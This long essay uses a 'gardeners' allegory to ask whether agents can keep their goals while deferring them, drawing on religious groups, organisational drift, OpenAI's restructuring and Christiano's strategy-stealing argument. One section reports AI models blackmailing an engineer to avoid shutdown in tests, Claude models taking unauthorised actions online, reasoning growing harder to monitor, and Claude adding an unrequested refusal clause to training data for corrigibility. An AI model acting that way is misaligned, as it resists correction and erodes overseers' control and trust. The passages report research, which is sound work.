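Some religious groups have made large sacrifices to keep a distinctive way of life for centuries. Amish churches in North America forbid their members to own cars or take electricity from the public grid, and most Amish children leave school at about 14. These practices close most professions to the Amish and make many kinds of work slower. Young people decide whether to accept baptism, usually at around 20, and the church may shun a baptised member who leaves.

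About 85 per cent or more of Amish children nevertheless join the church. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that the Amish population rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to 401,000 in 2024, an average of 3.4 per cent a year. Few outsiders join, so this growth comes almost entirely from large families and from children staying in the church.

As a rough calculation, if couples have six children and a generation lasts 27 years, a church that keeps 85 per cent of its children grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, and one that keeps 60 per cent grows by about 2.2 per cent. If the two start at the same size, the first has 3.6 times as many members after a century. *An Amish Paradox* (Hurst and McConnell, 2010) reported a retention gap this large within one Ohio settlement, where the strict Andy Weaver churches kept well over 90 per cent of their children and the more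 permissive New Order kept about 60 per cent. The New Order is also more lenient towards people who leave for similar churches, so the rules on technology may not explain the whole difference.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that strict demands can strengthen a group. Church members benefit from what the others contribute, for example by singing, teaching or helping the sick. Half-hearted members enjoy these benefits and give little back. The church can't easily measure commitment, but it can make demands that put off the half-hearted, such as wearing strange clothes or giving up alcohol. These demands also make life outside the church less attractive, so those who remain put more of their time into the church.

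Suppose half the members of a congregation each contribute ten hours a week and the other half two, and each member's benefit equals the average contribution, which is six. A dress rule reduces a committed member's benefit by the equivalent of three hours and a half-hearted member's by 11, because the half-hearted spend more time among outsiders. The half-hearted leave, the average contribution rises to ten, and each committed member's net benefit is seven. The committed members are better off than before, even though the clothes themselves are of no use to anyone. If the rule reduced their benefit by more than four, they would be worse off.

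Sosis and Bressler tested a related theory in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using records of 83 American communes from the 19th century. Religious communes lasted longer when they demanded more sacrifice from their members, but secular communes did not. A foundation with a secular aim therefore can't count on such demands to keep its members loyal.

Groups can give up a great deal to keep their goals unchanged. In *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000), the economist Eli Berman reported that ultra-Orthodox men in Israel typically studied full-time in religious seminaries until about the age of 40, although many had large families to support. Government subsidies paid for part of this. The Amish also depend on outsiders, because they refuse to fight and a state with a large army protects them.

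These groups show that preserving goals can increase a group's numbers enough to offset the disadvantages, at least where land and protection are available. They are weaker evidence that a group can keep its goals while putting off acting on them. The Amish live by their values every day, which may be part of how they keep them, while the gardeners plan to go for centuries without gardening. The Amish also keep their churches united partly by losing the people who disagree. Their way of life has changed too, and many now run workshops instead of farms. Whether that is drift depends on whether their ancestors cared about farming itself or about working close to their families and church.

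### How exactly anyone can choose a machine's values

Defenders of deferral often avoid most of these drawbacks by assuming that the successors are machines whose values someone has chosen exactly. Computers can already copy a trained AI model perfectly, but choosing its values in the first place is much harder. Engineers train a network of billions of numbers and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its values in a separate file. The problem returns whenever the model keeps learning or helps build a more capable successor. Hanson doubts that future machines will have a separate part for values that stays fixed while everything else changes.

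In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic describes the values it wants its model Claude to have and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on closing this gap. The researchers tested older models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations lowered this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much material, it fell to about 1 per cent.

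The researchers did equally well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount by using conversations in which the AI advised people about dilemmas they faced. This training also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of automated checks. Training on cases like the test improved the test results but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate checks. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

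So some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it is still far from instilling exactly the chosen values. After training on the documents, the model still gave different answers about what Claude believed and what it believed itself, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character. Kutasov and colleagues also could not rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

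Behaviour outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during security tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is especially worrying for deferral, which requires an agent to spend a long time on a narrow task without forgetting what the task is for. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) judged most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

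Checking may also become harder as models improve. Researchers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the models' internal activity directly.

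Machines might reduce the resources needed to preserve goals by doing some of the work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working autonomously, found ways to reduce ten measurable kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, without making the models less capable. But a machine that shapes its successors is also a delegate, and may give them some goals of its own.

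Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, gives what he calls a highly anecdotal example. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents for training another model to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change itself if it found the change abhorrent. The training had no effect on whether the model consented to objectionable retraining, and when Lundqvist pressed Claude to explain, it acknowledged that he had not asked for the clause. The clause may have been an innocent mistake, and it may not be why the training failed. Lundqvist found it because he was running a small experiment and could question Claude, but the gardeners' descendants may be unable to question the machine responsible after a thousand handovers.

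## Whether competing changes what the competitor wants

The gardeners can guard against copying errors and disloyal stewards, but the contest itself may change what they want. For centuries they would build ships, defend islands and reward whoever did this best. By the end they might want islands more than gardens. An instrumental value would then have become a terminal one.

### Motives that outlive their purpose

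In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then stop depending on them. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A miser who learned thrift in hard times keeps hoarding after they end. A businessman who has long been secure works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on plans he may have first made in order to be secure.

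Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often still performed it when full, and factory workers who sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended. Behaviour can evidently outlast its reward for a time, but this doesn't show that the rats or workers had come to want it for its own sake.

The psychologist William McDougall had objected that if practice turned means into motives, people's best-practised skills should motivate them most strongly. Yet people are well practised at walking and dressing, and usually do both for some other reason. Allport accepted the point and narrowed the theory to say that a means remains a motive in itself only while it is unfinished. Someone learning to drive is eager to drive, but a skilled driver mostly uses the car to get somewhere. Science, religion and craftsmanship are never finished,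 so they can keep motivating people for their own sake.

On this account, accumulating resources for a long time is risky because there is always more to gather and a rival to stay ahead of. Aiming for 40 islands, rather than as many as possible, would give the gardeners a point at which they can stop. But they could fall behind if the breeders keep going.

New motives can be better than the old ones. Allport describes mothers who at first look after an unwanted child out of fear of the neighbours or the law. They come to love the child, and keep loving it even if it grows up to bring them only trouble.

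### How an organisation's aims can change

In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Merton described a similar change in organisations. A large organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to feel strongly about following rules. It makes these feelings stronger than necessary, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Steady promotion and pensions also reward cautious rule-following. The officials' loyalty then moves from the organisation's purpose to the rules themselves, and in Merton's words "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

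Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, in a part of Antarctica that Americans had explored and occupied.

Officials like these make an organisation slower, so competition may limit the damage. Merton notes that customers can leave a private firm that treats them badly, but not a government office. Love of growth, by contrast, can help an organisation win.

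An organisation can also come to be led by people who love growth without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose one in ten of the gardeners' young officers enjoys conquest for its own sake, and that these officers are twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. After four promotions, they make up 64 per cent of the commanders. If they are only 10 per cent more likely, they make up 14 per cent. Merton asked whether bureaucracies select certain personalities or produce them, and in this example selection alone explains the change.

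If critics of deferral are right that wanting power for its own sake gives a competitor an advantage, selection will also favour competitors who want it that way, with locust-like values as the extreme case. Such an agent never has to ask whether it is time to stop. An agent with perfect self-control might compete just as hard without enjoying it, but few human organisations have managed without bonuses, medals and promotions, which all reward people for pursuing the means.

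Shortage of time has a similar effect. A captain has no time to work out whether holding a particular harbour will eventually lead to more gardens, so the gardeners teach a simple rule, such as never giving up a harbour. Officers who know the reason for the rule can drop it when it stops working, but those who learned only the rule may come to treat it as a matter of honour. Merton's earlier essay *Social Structure and Anomie* describes groups in which people have forgotten the original purposes and keep to the prescribed conduct almost obsessively.

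### A charity that became a very profitable bank

The microfinance lender Compartamos, whose name means "let us share", began in Mexico in 1990 as a non-profit making very small loans to poor women. According to CGAP (2007), a development group that had given it grants, Compartamos raised its interest rate above 100 per cent a year in 1995 to avoid losses from inflation and a falling peso. After inflation fell, its managers considered lowering the rate but kept it high to pay for expansion, because they wanted to reach a million poor women as soon as possible. This was a form of deferral, in which existing borrowers paid more so that others could borrow later.

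In 2000 Compartamos moved its lending into a for-profit company. Its number of borrowers had been growing by 24 per cent a year. After the move it grew by 46 per cent a year, from about 64,000 in 2000 to 617,000 in 2006. At the old rate it would have reached about 233,000, though the change of legal form may not explain all of the difference.

In April 2007 the owners sold 30 per cent of the shares for about $450 million, having paid around $6 million for the whole company. Roughly a third of the proceeds went to private shareholders, including directors and managers. Most of the rest went to non-profit groups and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank. None of it funded new loans, because the owners were selling shares they already held.

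The Mexican lender Compartamos earned interest of about 86 per cent a year on its loans in 2005, and a sales tax raised the borrowers' cost above 100 per cent. Much of the interest covered expenses, since a tiny loan takes nearly as much work as a large one. But CGAP calculated that Compartamos could have charged 68 per cent and still made the 15 per cent return on equity that was normal for Mexican banks.

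CGAP thought the high rates defensible while Compartamos was a charity, because all the profits would eventually serve poor Mexicans. After 2000, the same rates also enriched shareholders. By then many socially minded investors were looking for microfinance lenders to fund, so Compartamos could probably have grown quickly while charging less. CGAP concluded that there were "serious questions" about whether the lender had given enough weight to its clients' interests (quoted in Salmon 2007, *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*).

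Compartamos preferred ordinary investors because its leaders believed microfinance would reach far more people once Mexican banks saw it as a normal business. New social investors with large holdings might also have taken control from the founders. The Star Tribune reported that the bank defended its approach in an 11-page letter to other microlenders, while critics such as Muhammad Yunus, who shared the Nobel peace prize with his own Grameen Bank, thought it no better than a loan shark.

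### Evidence from many lenders

Researchers call it mission drift when a lender moves away from the poor people it set out to serve. They usually measure it by loan size, since richer customers tend to borrow more. In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, larger lenders tended to have better-off customers. This comparison can't show whether growth changed the lenders or whether lenders with better-off customers found it easier to grow.

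In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Mersland and Strøm tracked 379 lenders in 74 countries, using ratings from an 11-year period. Average loan size did not rise across the industry, and lenders did not shift towards cities or from group loans to individual ones. However, lenders with higher profits per customer tended to make larger loans, so there seems to have been pressure towards drift, even though it was not the general rule.

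Loan size is a poor measure of whether a microlender has kept to its mission of serving the poor. Armendáriz and Szafarz pointed out in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011) that loans may grow because poor customers repay and then borrow more, or because a lender uses profits from richer customers to serve poorer ones. Small loans are not proof that a lender has kept to its mission either. Compartamos's average loan in 2005 was only 5.4 per cent of Mexico's national income per person, against a median of 43.5 per cent for microlenders worldwide. By loan size it looked unusually faithful to its mission, and only its prices and profits gave reason to doubt that it was.

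High interest rates do not prove that the bank's aims changed either. In *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit*, Karlan and Zinman (2019) studied interest rates that the bank set at random in 80 regions for 29 months. A 1 per cent lower rate increased borrowing by 1.1 per cent in the first year and by 2.9 per cent by the third. Cutting the rate by a tenth would therefore leave interest income roughly unchanged in the first year but raise it by about 16 per cent in the third. More lending also costs the bank more, but they found that profits rose from the second year, although the estimates were noisy. Lower rates therefore served both borrowers and shareholders. If this was already true before the share sale, the high rates look more like a mistake than a sign that the managers cared only about profit.

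### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also began as a non-profit. Its founders announced in 2015 that it would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, far more than donors were giving. They set up a company that the non-profit controlled and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limits would go to the non-profit.

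In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which removed the limits on investors' returns. Its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider its stated mission as well as its owners' profits. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth around $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

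OpenAI's argument is close to the general case for deferral. The company says that its mission requires enormous amounts of capital, that investors want ordinary shares, and that the Foundation will have more to spend if the company does well. The Foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI had also dropped an earlier plan to end the non-profit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

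Former employees, law professors and others had opposed that plan in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025). They argued that the founders had created the non-profit's control and the limits on profit to protect the mission from commercial pressure, so investors' dislike of these safeguards was a poor reason to remove them. After the final agreement, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, and the campaign group Public Citizen doubted that the Foundation would exercise much independent control.

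A simplified example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose investors' limited claims added up to $1 trillion, and the non-profit would have received only what was left over. If the company eventually made $1 trillion for its owners, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules, but would get $260 billion from its new 26 per cent share. If the company made $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $2.6 trillion instead of the $9 trillion it would have received under the old rules. The old rules are better for the non-profit if the total exceeds about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the difference.

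The non-profit therefore gave up the most in the outcomes the founders had designed the limits for. But OpenAI might never reach those outcomes without investors who refuse limits, in which case the non-profit gave up little that it could have had.

### Drift or a sensible change of plan

Leaders who cared only about the original purpose might have made many of the same decisions, since Compartamos needed money to grow and OpenAI needed computers. A change in values counts as drift if the founders would have rejected it after learning the facts. Founders who have stayed on and become rich are poor judges of this, because they can no longer say what they would have thought without the money.

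A change that outlasts its original reason can be a sign that an organization's values have drifted. Compartamos raised its interest rates because of inflation and kept them high after inflation fell. That would be a clear sign of drift if its managers had given no other reason, but they gave a new one, faster expansion, and the expansion did happen. Giving a new reason each time an old one stops applying is suspicious, but it doesn't prove drift.

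It also matters whether the leaders looked for a less damaging way to get the same growth. CGAP's criticism of Compartamos is strong because other money was available after 2000. The equivalent criticism of OpenAI would be that it could have raised enough capital while keeping some limit on returns. Investors put billions into OpenAI while it limited returns, but that doesn't show they would have provided the much larger sums it wanted later.

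### Whether competition produces kindness

These worries assume that competition replaces good values with worse ones. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge argued that competition produced many good human values. People who cooperate usually beat people who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps a group punish cheats, and envy makes people resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Curiosity and play lead people to explore. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as honour, charity and justice, which made it easier for strangers to work together.

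Millidge adds that fierce competition can leave more than one kind of competitor. Many species of plankton still exist after competing for a very long time in a fairly uniform ocean. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This makes it less likely that a single type of growth-maximiser would take over, though a world with many kinds of competitor might still contain no gardeners.

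Cooperative values develop only in certain circumstances, and Millidge lists six.

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that the others can band together against one that cheats.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other. Two agents with completely opposed aims have nothing to trade.
- Cheating and deception are possible, but the group can keep them under control. If nobody could cheat, many values that exist to prevent cheating would have no use.
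- Agents meet repeatedly, and remember or hear about how others behaved.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They have limited time and ability to calculate. "Thou shalt not steal" saves people from working out each time whether a theft would pay.

Advanced AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could have longer memories, exchange thoughts directly and inspect one another for signs of deception. But Millidge also describes ways they might fail to meet them. One system could become more powerful than all the others combined, or systems might calculate so well that they never need moral rules.

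The condition about repeated meetings can be made exact with the payoffs from Gauthier's game, in which a successful cheat gets 1, two cooperators get two-thirds each and two cheats get one-third each. Suppose that anyone who has been cheated never cooperates with the cheat again. If q is the chance of another meeting after each one, cooperating pays as long as

(2/3)/(1 − q) ≥ 1 + q(1/3)/(1 − q),

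which is true when q is at least one half. If one side becomes strong enough to gain 5 by cheating, q has to be at least 93 per cent. If both sides know which meeting will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to protect in the meeting before it either, and by the same reasoning cooperation fails all the way back to the first.

In a reply published with Millidge's talk, one reader distinguished valuing a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. Useful friendliness may be a habit rather than a calculation made each time, but people drop habits easily when circumstances change. A child who always asks their parents for lifts stops once they can drive. Allies who cooperate only because it benefits them would betray one another as soon as it no longer did, and the reader did not think such cooperation worth preserving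 for its own sake. Others pointed out that cooperation between powerful machines need not include humans, and that humans have often treated weaker animals badly.

This reply is strongest when the agents can calculate well. Human evolution produced people who care about their friends even when it doesn't benefit them, probably because our ancestors could not reliably work out when betrayal would be safe. Competition between better calculators might not have the same result. One comment in the discussion made the more modest claim that competition can produce goodness, and has done so in humans, but does not always do so.

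Deferral is risky because the gardeners plan to enjoy their gardens after the contest ends, when allies who cooperated only for advantage have the least reason to keep their promises. If competing has led the gardeners to value these alliances for their own sake, but their allies haven't changed in the same way, the gardeners will be kinder but also easier to rob.

### Signs that means have become ends

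An observer can learn little about what an agent wants from how hard it competes, because an agent that is waiting to act on its values saves as much as one that wants growth for its own sake. The observer can learn more from cases where the agent must choose between growth and its original purpose.

- The agent turns down chances to serve its purpose that would cost it almost no growth. A lender that kept its rates high after learning that lower ones were at least as profitable would be an example, unless its managers were simply incompetent.
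- The date for spending keeps moving. Gardeners who promised to plant when they had 40 islands might have a good reason to wait for 80, but a third postponement should worry anyone who still wants gardens.
- It goes on growing when growth destroys what it was for, like Allport's businessman who works himself back into poverty.
- Its leaders remove promises that would have forced them to spend, especially if they personally gain by doing so.
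- They know last year's growth to a decimal place but have never tried to measure whether they are serving the purpose.
- People who are indifferent to the purpose reach the top, and those who keep asking about it leave.

A moving date is the easiest of these to check, because the founders can write it down before the contest starts and give outsiders a copy. They should also write down which facts would justify waiting longer. Otherwise their successors might keep to the date as rigidly as the officials who refused Balchen his papers, and start planting while the breeders' ships are still on their way.

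## Checking for moves that rivals have and the agent cannot copy

Even if the gardeners keep their goals and their planting date throughout the contest, they can still lose if the breeders have a winning move that the gardeners cannot make. The strategy-stealing assumption is that there are no such moves, or at least none that matter much. Its name comes from a proof about board games.

### Stealing a strategy in a board game

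The mathematician John Nash used the proof in the 1940s to show that the first player can always win at Hex, a game that can't end in a draw. The proof is easiest to follow in noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if they had gone second. If the strategy called for the square they had already taken, they could put a cross anywhere else and ignore that one instead. An extra cross never hurts, so the first player would always win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

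The proof works only if both players have the same moves with the same results and an extra move is never a disadvantage. Chess doesn't meet the second condition, because in some positions every available move makes the player's position worse. Go doesn't meet the first under modern rules, because the second player gets extra points to make up for starting later.

The strategy-stealing proof shows only that an equally good strategy exists, without revealing what it is. In gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the same reasoning shows that the second player can't have a guaranteed win, yet people who go second often win. Copying an opponent's moves after seeing them is different, and usually a bad idea, because some moves, such as shooting first in a gunfight, only work for whoever makes them first.

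### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano applied the idea to the long-run future, using the example of an unwanted AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources. People control the rest, so they could form 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as effective at gaining influence. By symmetry, all 100 competitors should expect equal shares of influence, so people should expect 99 per cent in total. If the winner takes everything, people would have a 1 per cent chance of ending up with no influence.

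The 99 groups need flexible influence, which is power or resources whose use they can decide later, so they do not have to know yet what they will eventually want. The assumption is that for any plan the AI could follow, a group of people of the same size has a similar plan that would give them about as much flexible influence.

Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for gathering resources. An AI that works for people can run the same business as its rival and pay the profits into a different account. He also thinks present decisions hardly change the total resources available, because faster progress might bring space settlement forward by decades, while astronomical events take far longer. If the total is nearly fixed, agents compete mainly over their shares of it. He concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default that he would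 drop if enough exceptions turned up. One exception he mentions is a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one party's values. The other party can't copy its manoeuvres and may have to set up a different parliament.

### What a coalition can guarantee

Christiano took the argument about 99 groups from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a precise version in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017). In the paper's game, each of n players chooses an action, and the players then divide a prize based on their actions and possibly on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The shares add up to 1, and the game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions they would swap shares.

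Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows how everyone else will choose. It can then expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the outsiders make up exactly 1/k of the players, the coalition can split into k − 1 groups of the same size as the outsiders. Each group chooses its actions by the same method as the outsiders, including any random choices. All k groups are then in the same position, so each expects 1/k of the prize, and the coalition as a whole expects (k − 1)/k. With 99 players against one, k is 100, so the coalition can expect at least 99% of the prize.

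Minorities have no such guarantee. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number share the prize equally. If 60 of them secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 40 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it too, so the 60 expect more than 99.9 per cent of the prize. The 40 can also agree on a number, but the 60's number will still be more popular. Christiano gives the more familiar example of preferring to work with people who share one's values. A majority can copy this from a minority because it has at least as many like-minded people to work with, but a minority copying a majority soon runs out of partners.

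This limits how much comfort the gardeners can take from the theorem. If they own a tenth of the archipelago, it promises them nothing.

Even a majority can get less than its proportional share. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone who chose the more common colour pays £1, which the other players share equally. Two players agree that one will choose red and the other blue. The other three can do no better than split two and one, so that three players pay and two collect £1.50 each. The pair gains 50 pence overall and the three lose it. If each player had put in £1 at the start, the three would leave with half of the £5, despite being 60 per cent of the players. The theorem guarantees them exactly half, because their share of the players is between one half and two-thirds. Only two of the three can copy the pair, and the third loses money to everyone else, whereas a group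 of 99 players facing one would have nobody left over.

The theorem's assumptions are harder to meet outside a game. The majority has to know the minority's plan, but small groups are usually better at hiding from large ones than the reverse. Taylor notes that a group's best action also depends on where it is. If a rival grows rich by mining the copper under its own land, digging an equally deep hole where there is no copper achieves nothing. The majority has to copy the way the rival turns its circumstances into wealth, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the rival's actions. The total prize also has to stay the same whatever anyone does, and it doesn't if someone can destroy part of it.

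However, the majority does not need to be better organised than its rival. Each of the 99 groups makes its random choices separately, so the members of each group need to coordinate only as well as the minority's members do.

### Threatening to destroy everything

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AI with the aims they choose. Others concern heirs, institutions, and what people want besides long-run influence, including scruples about means. Six of the eleven describe disadvantages an agent could still face even if it had kept its goals and had no scruples.

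One move that rivals have and the agent cannot copy is threatening to destroy what both sides want. In Christiano's example, a minority with 1 per cent of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half.

Suppose the gardeners own 99 islands and a sect owns one. Both value every island equally. The sect has a weapon that would sink all 100, and it demands 49 more islands. If it has bound itself to fire when refused, it stands to gain 49 islands or lose one, so the threat is worth making if the chance of refusal is below 98 per cent. The gardeners could build the same weapon and demand the sect's island, but they can't copy the sect's advantage of having little to lose. They would stand to gain one island or lose 99, so their threat is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 1 per cent.

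The sect's threat doesn't need to be very believable. If the gardeners think the sect would fire with probability p if they refused, they would lose 99p islands on average by refusing, so they would rather give up any smaller number.

| Chance that the sect would fire if refused | Most the gardeners would pay, in islands | What the sect would then own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 10 per cent | 9.9 | 10.9 |
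| 49.5 per cent | 49 | 50 |
| 90 per cent | 89.1 | 90.1 |

A threat that is 99 per cent likely to be a bluff could therefore double the sect's holdings, and the sect could make another demand next year.

The gardeners' best defence is a reputation for never giving in. If the sect is certain they will refuse, it would lose an island by firing and gain nothing. But the sect may commit itself first, for example by building a machine that fires automatically unless the gardeners hand over the islands by a certain date. If both sides have made such commitments, everyone drowns. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being a big one.

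### Taking risks that others refuse

A reckless rival can gain an advantage without threatening anyone. Suppose a new source of energy would give its user the equivalent of one extra island, but might destroy the whole archipelago. The sect would go from one island to two, so it should accept any risk below 50 per cent. The gardeners would go from 99 islands to 100, so they should accept only risks below 1 per cent. The sect cares about survival as much as the gardeners do, but it owns much less of the archipelago.

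If the risk is 2 per cent, the gardeners could copy the sect by dividing into 99 groups that each use the new source, but the archipelago would then have about a 13 per cent chance of surviving.

Caution can even make an agent concede without competing. Suppose powers A and B are racing for control of the world. B cares only about winning. A would prefer to win but would find B's victory tolerable, and a catastrophe would be worth nothing to either of them.

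| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can surrender, wait, or launch a dangerous project that has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race and a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If A waits, B has the same three options. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. Each side values its own victory at 3, and A values B's victory at 2. If A waits, B will launch, because B can expect 1.8 from launching (60 per cent of 3) and only 1.5 from waiting (half of 3). A can therefore expect 1.2 from waiting (60 per cent of 2). It can expect 1.8 from launching and gets 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. If A cared as little about B's victory as B does about A's, it would launch the project.

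Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because he thinks trying to kill everyone is a much easier way to cause extinction than having an accident. Wei Dai replied under Christiano's post that some people might want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build machines with that aim. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

The size of a rival's advantage depends on what technology allows. Physicists have speculated that empty space might collapse into a more stable state, and that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. In a later discussion of these problems, one participant guessed that there was about a 40 per cent chance that advanced agents could trigger this, though the physics is very uncertain. If they could, any group with the right equipment could end the contest for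 everybody, however small its share of resources.

### People who can be killed or talked round

Unlike humans, a machine that wants only paperclips doesn't need food, clean air or protection from disease, so it could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on. Christiano notes that humans could also have the advantage, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure, such as chip factories and power stations, that may be easier to wreck than a forest.

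Flexible influence makes this weakness worse. If people have not yet decided what they want, their machines have to keep them alive to ask them later. A rival can therefore defeat the plan by killing the people, without touching their wealth. People who have already decided everything they want are safer in this respect, but they can no longer change their minds. Christiano suggests that, as a last resort, machines could store people somewhere safe and revive them after the contest. He thinks this would work and that most people would hate it, but he considers it almost certain that it won't be necessary.

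If a machine's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival may not need to kill anyone, because it can try to change what the owner wants. The owner could prevent this by talking to almost nobody, except under very careful supervision. Christiano suspects this threat might be worse than physical danger, because people may be fairly happy to live far from anything frightening but would find it much harder to give up one another's company.

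Some values are also easier to spread by argument than others. Christiano gives the example of maximising the complexity of the universe, a doctrine that might win converts more easily than a subtle mixture of kindness, freedom and beauty. People who hold the subtler values can copy their rivals' printing presses and skill at public speaking, but they can't copy the simpler message without changing their own.

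Even a small difference in persuasiveness compounds like any other growth gap.

Christiano ranks persuasion above the dangers to people's bodies and minds, partly because it matters before anyone has very powerful AI. He has mixed feelings about it, because people can change their minds for good reasons, and he would not want to protect his present opinions from every argument. He worries about persuasion that has little to do with reasons. If a computer searched through billions of arguments and found one that could convert almost anybody to maximising complexity, its success would not show that complexity is worth maximising.

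### Goals that are easy to agree on

Agents with simple goals may find it easier to work together. Two machines that both want paperclips can pool their resources without a contract, since neither minds which of them uses the steel, while two families who want "a good life for our descendants" have to agree on who decides, how to settle disputes, and what happens if one of them changes its mind. This difference could let the minority act as a single group while the majority's 99 groups still disagree.

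The damage is limited as long as unity gives the minority a fixed advantage rather than faster growth. If working together makes the minority twice as effective, its 1 per cent share counts for about 2 per cent, and if ten times as effective, about 9 per cent. The majority can also reduce its own quarrels. Families that cannot agree on how to use a shared fund could divide it or draw lots for it, and they would lose nothing on average if they value resources linearly.

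Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually, because otherwise there would be some change that all of them wanted. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, when it might be very hard, especially across the distances of space. The history of government partly supports both views. People with complicated and conflicting wants have built states and companies with millions of members, but it took thousands of years, and many have been unstable.

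### Whether an obedient assistant can plan as well as its rival

Christiano hopes that people will compete with the help of AI systems that stay under their control. Each system would serve its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it, rather than pursue a distant goal of its own. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai asked how such a system could keep up with a rival that plans centuries ahead with superhuman skill.

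Wei Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a much stronger machine. The player can see the machine getting into better positions, but this doesn't help. To keep up, the player would have to hand every decision to another machine that simply plays to win, and would then no longer control the game. Similarly, a user may not realise that a certain harbour, patent or reputation will be decisive in 50 years, so an assistant that waits for instructions will not acquire it.

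Christiano answered that the assistant would use whatever method the rival had used to find its plan, rather than watch the rival and imitate it. A short-term preference, as he meant it, is closer to "get me influence that I can use later, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to an instruction to start a car company. If the user believes the rival is gathering more useful things, an assistant that serves the user well will gather the same things.

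Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's argument used "short-term preferences" in two ways. The preferences seemed narrow, like arranging an appointment or fixing a bug, when Christiano argued that such assistants would be safe, but broad enough to cover the pursuit of power when he argued that they could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow versions were steps in training an assistant, not the finished product. He used "preferences" to mean what users would want after careful thought, which may differ from what they say at the time.

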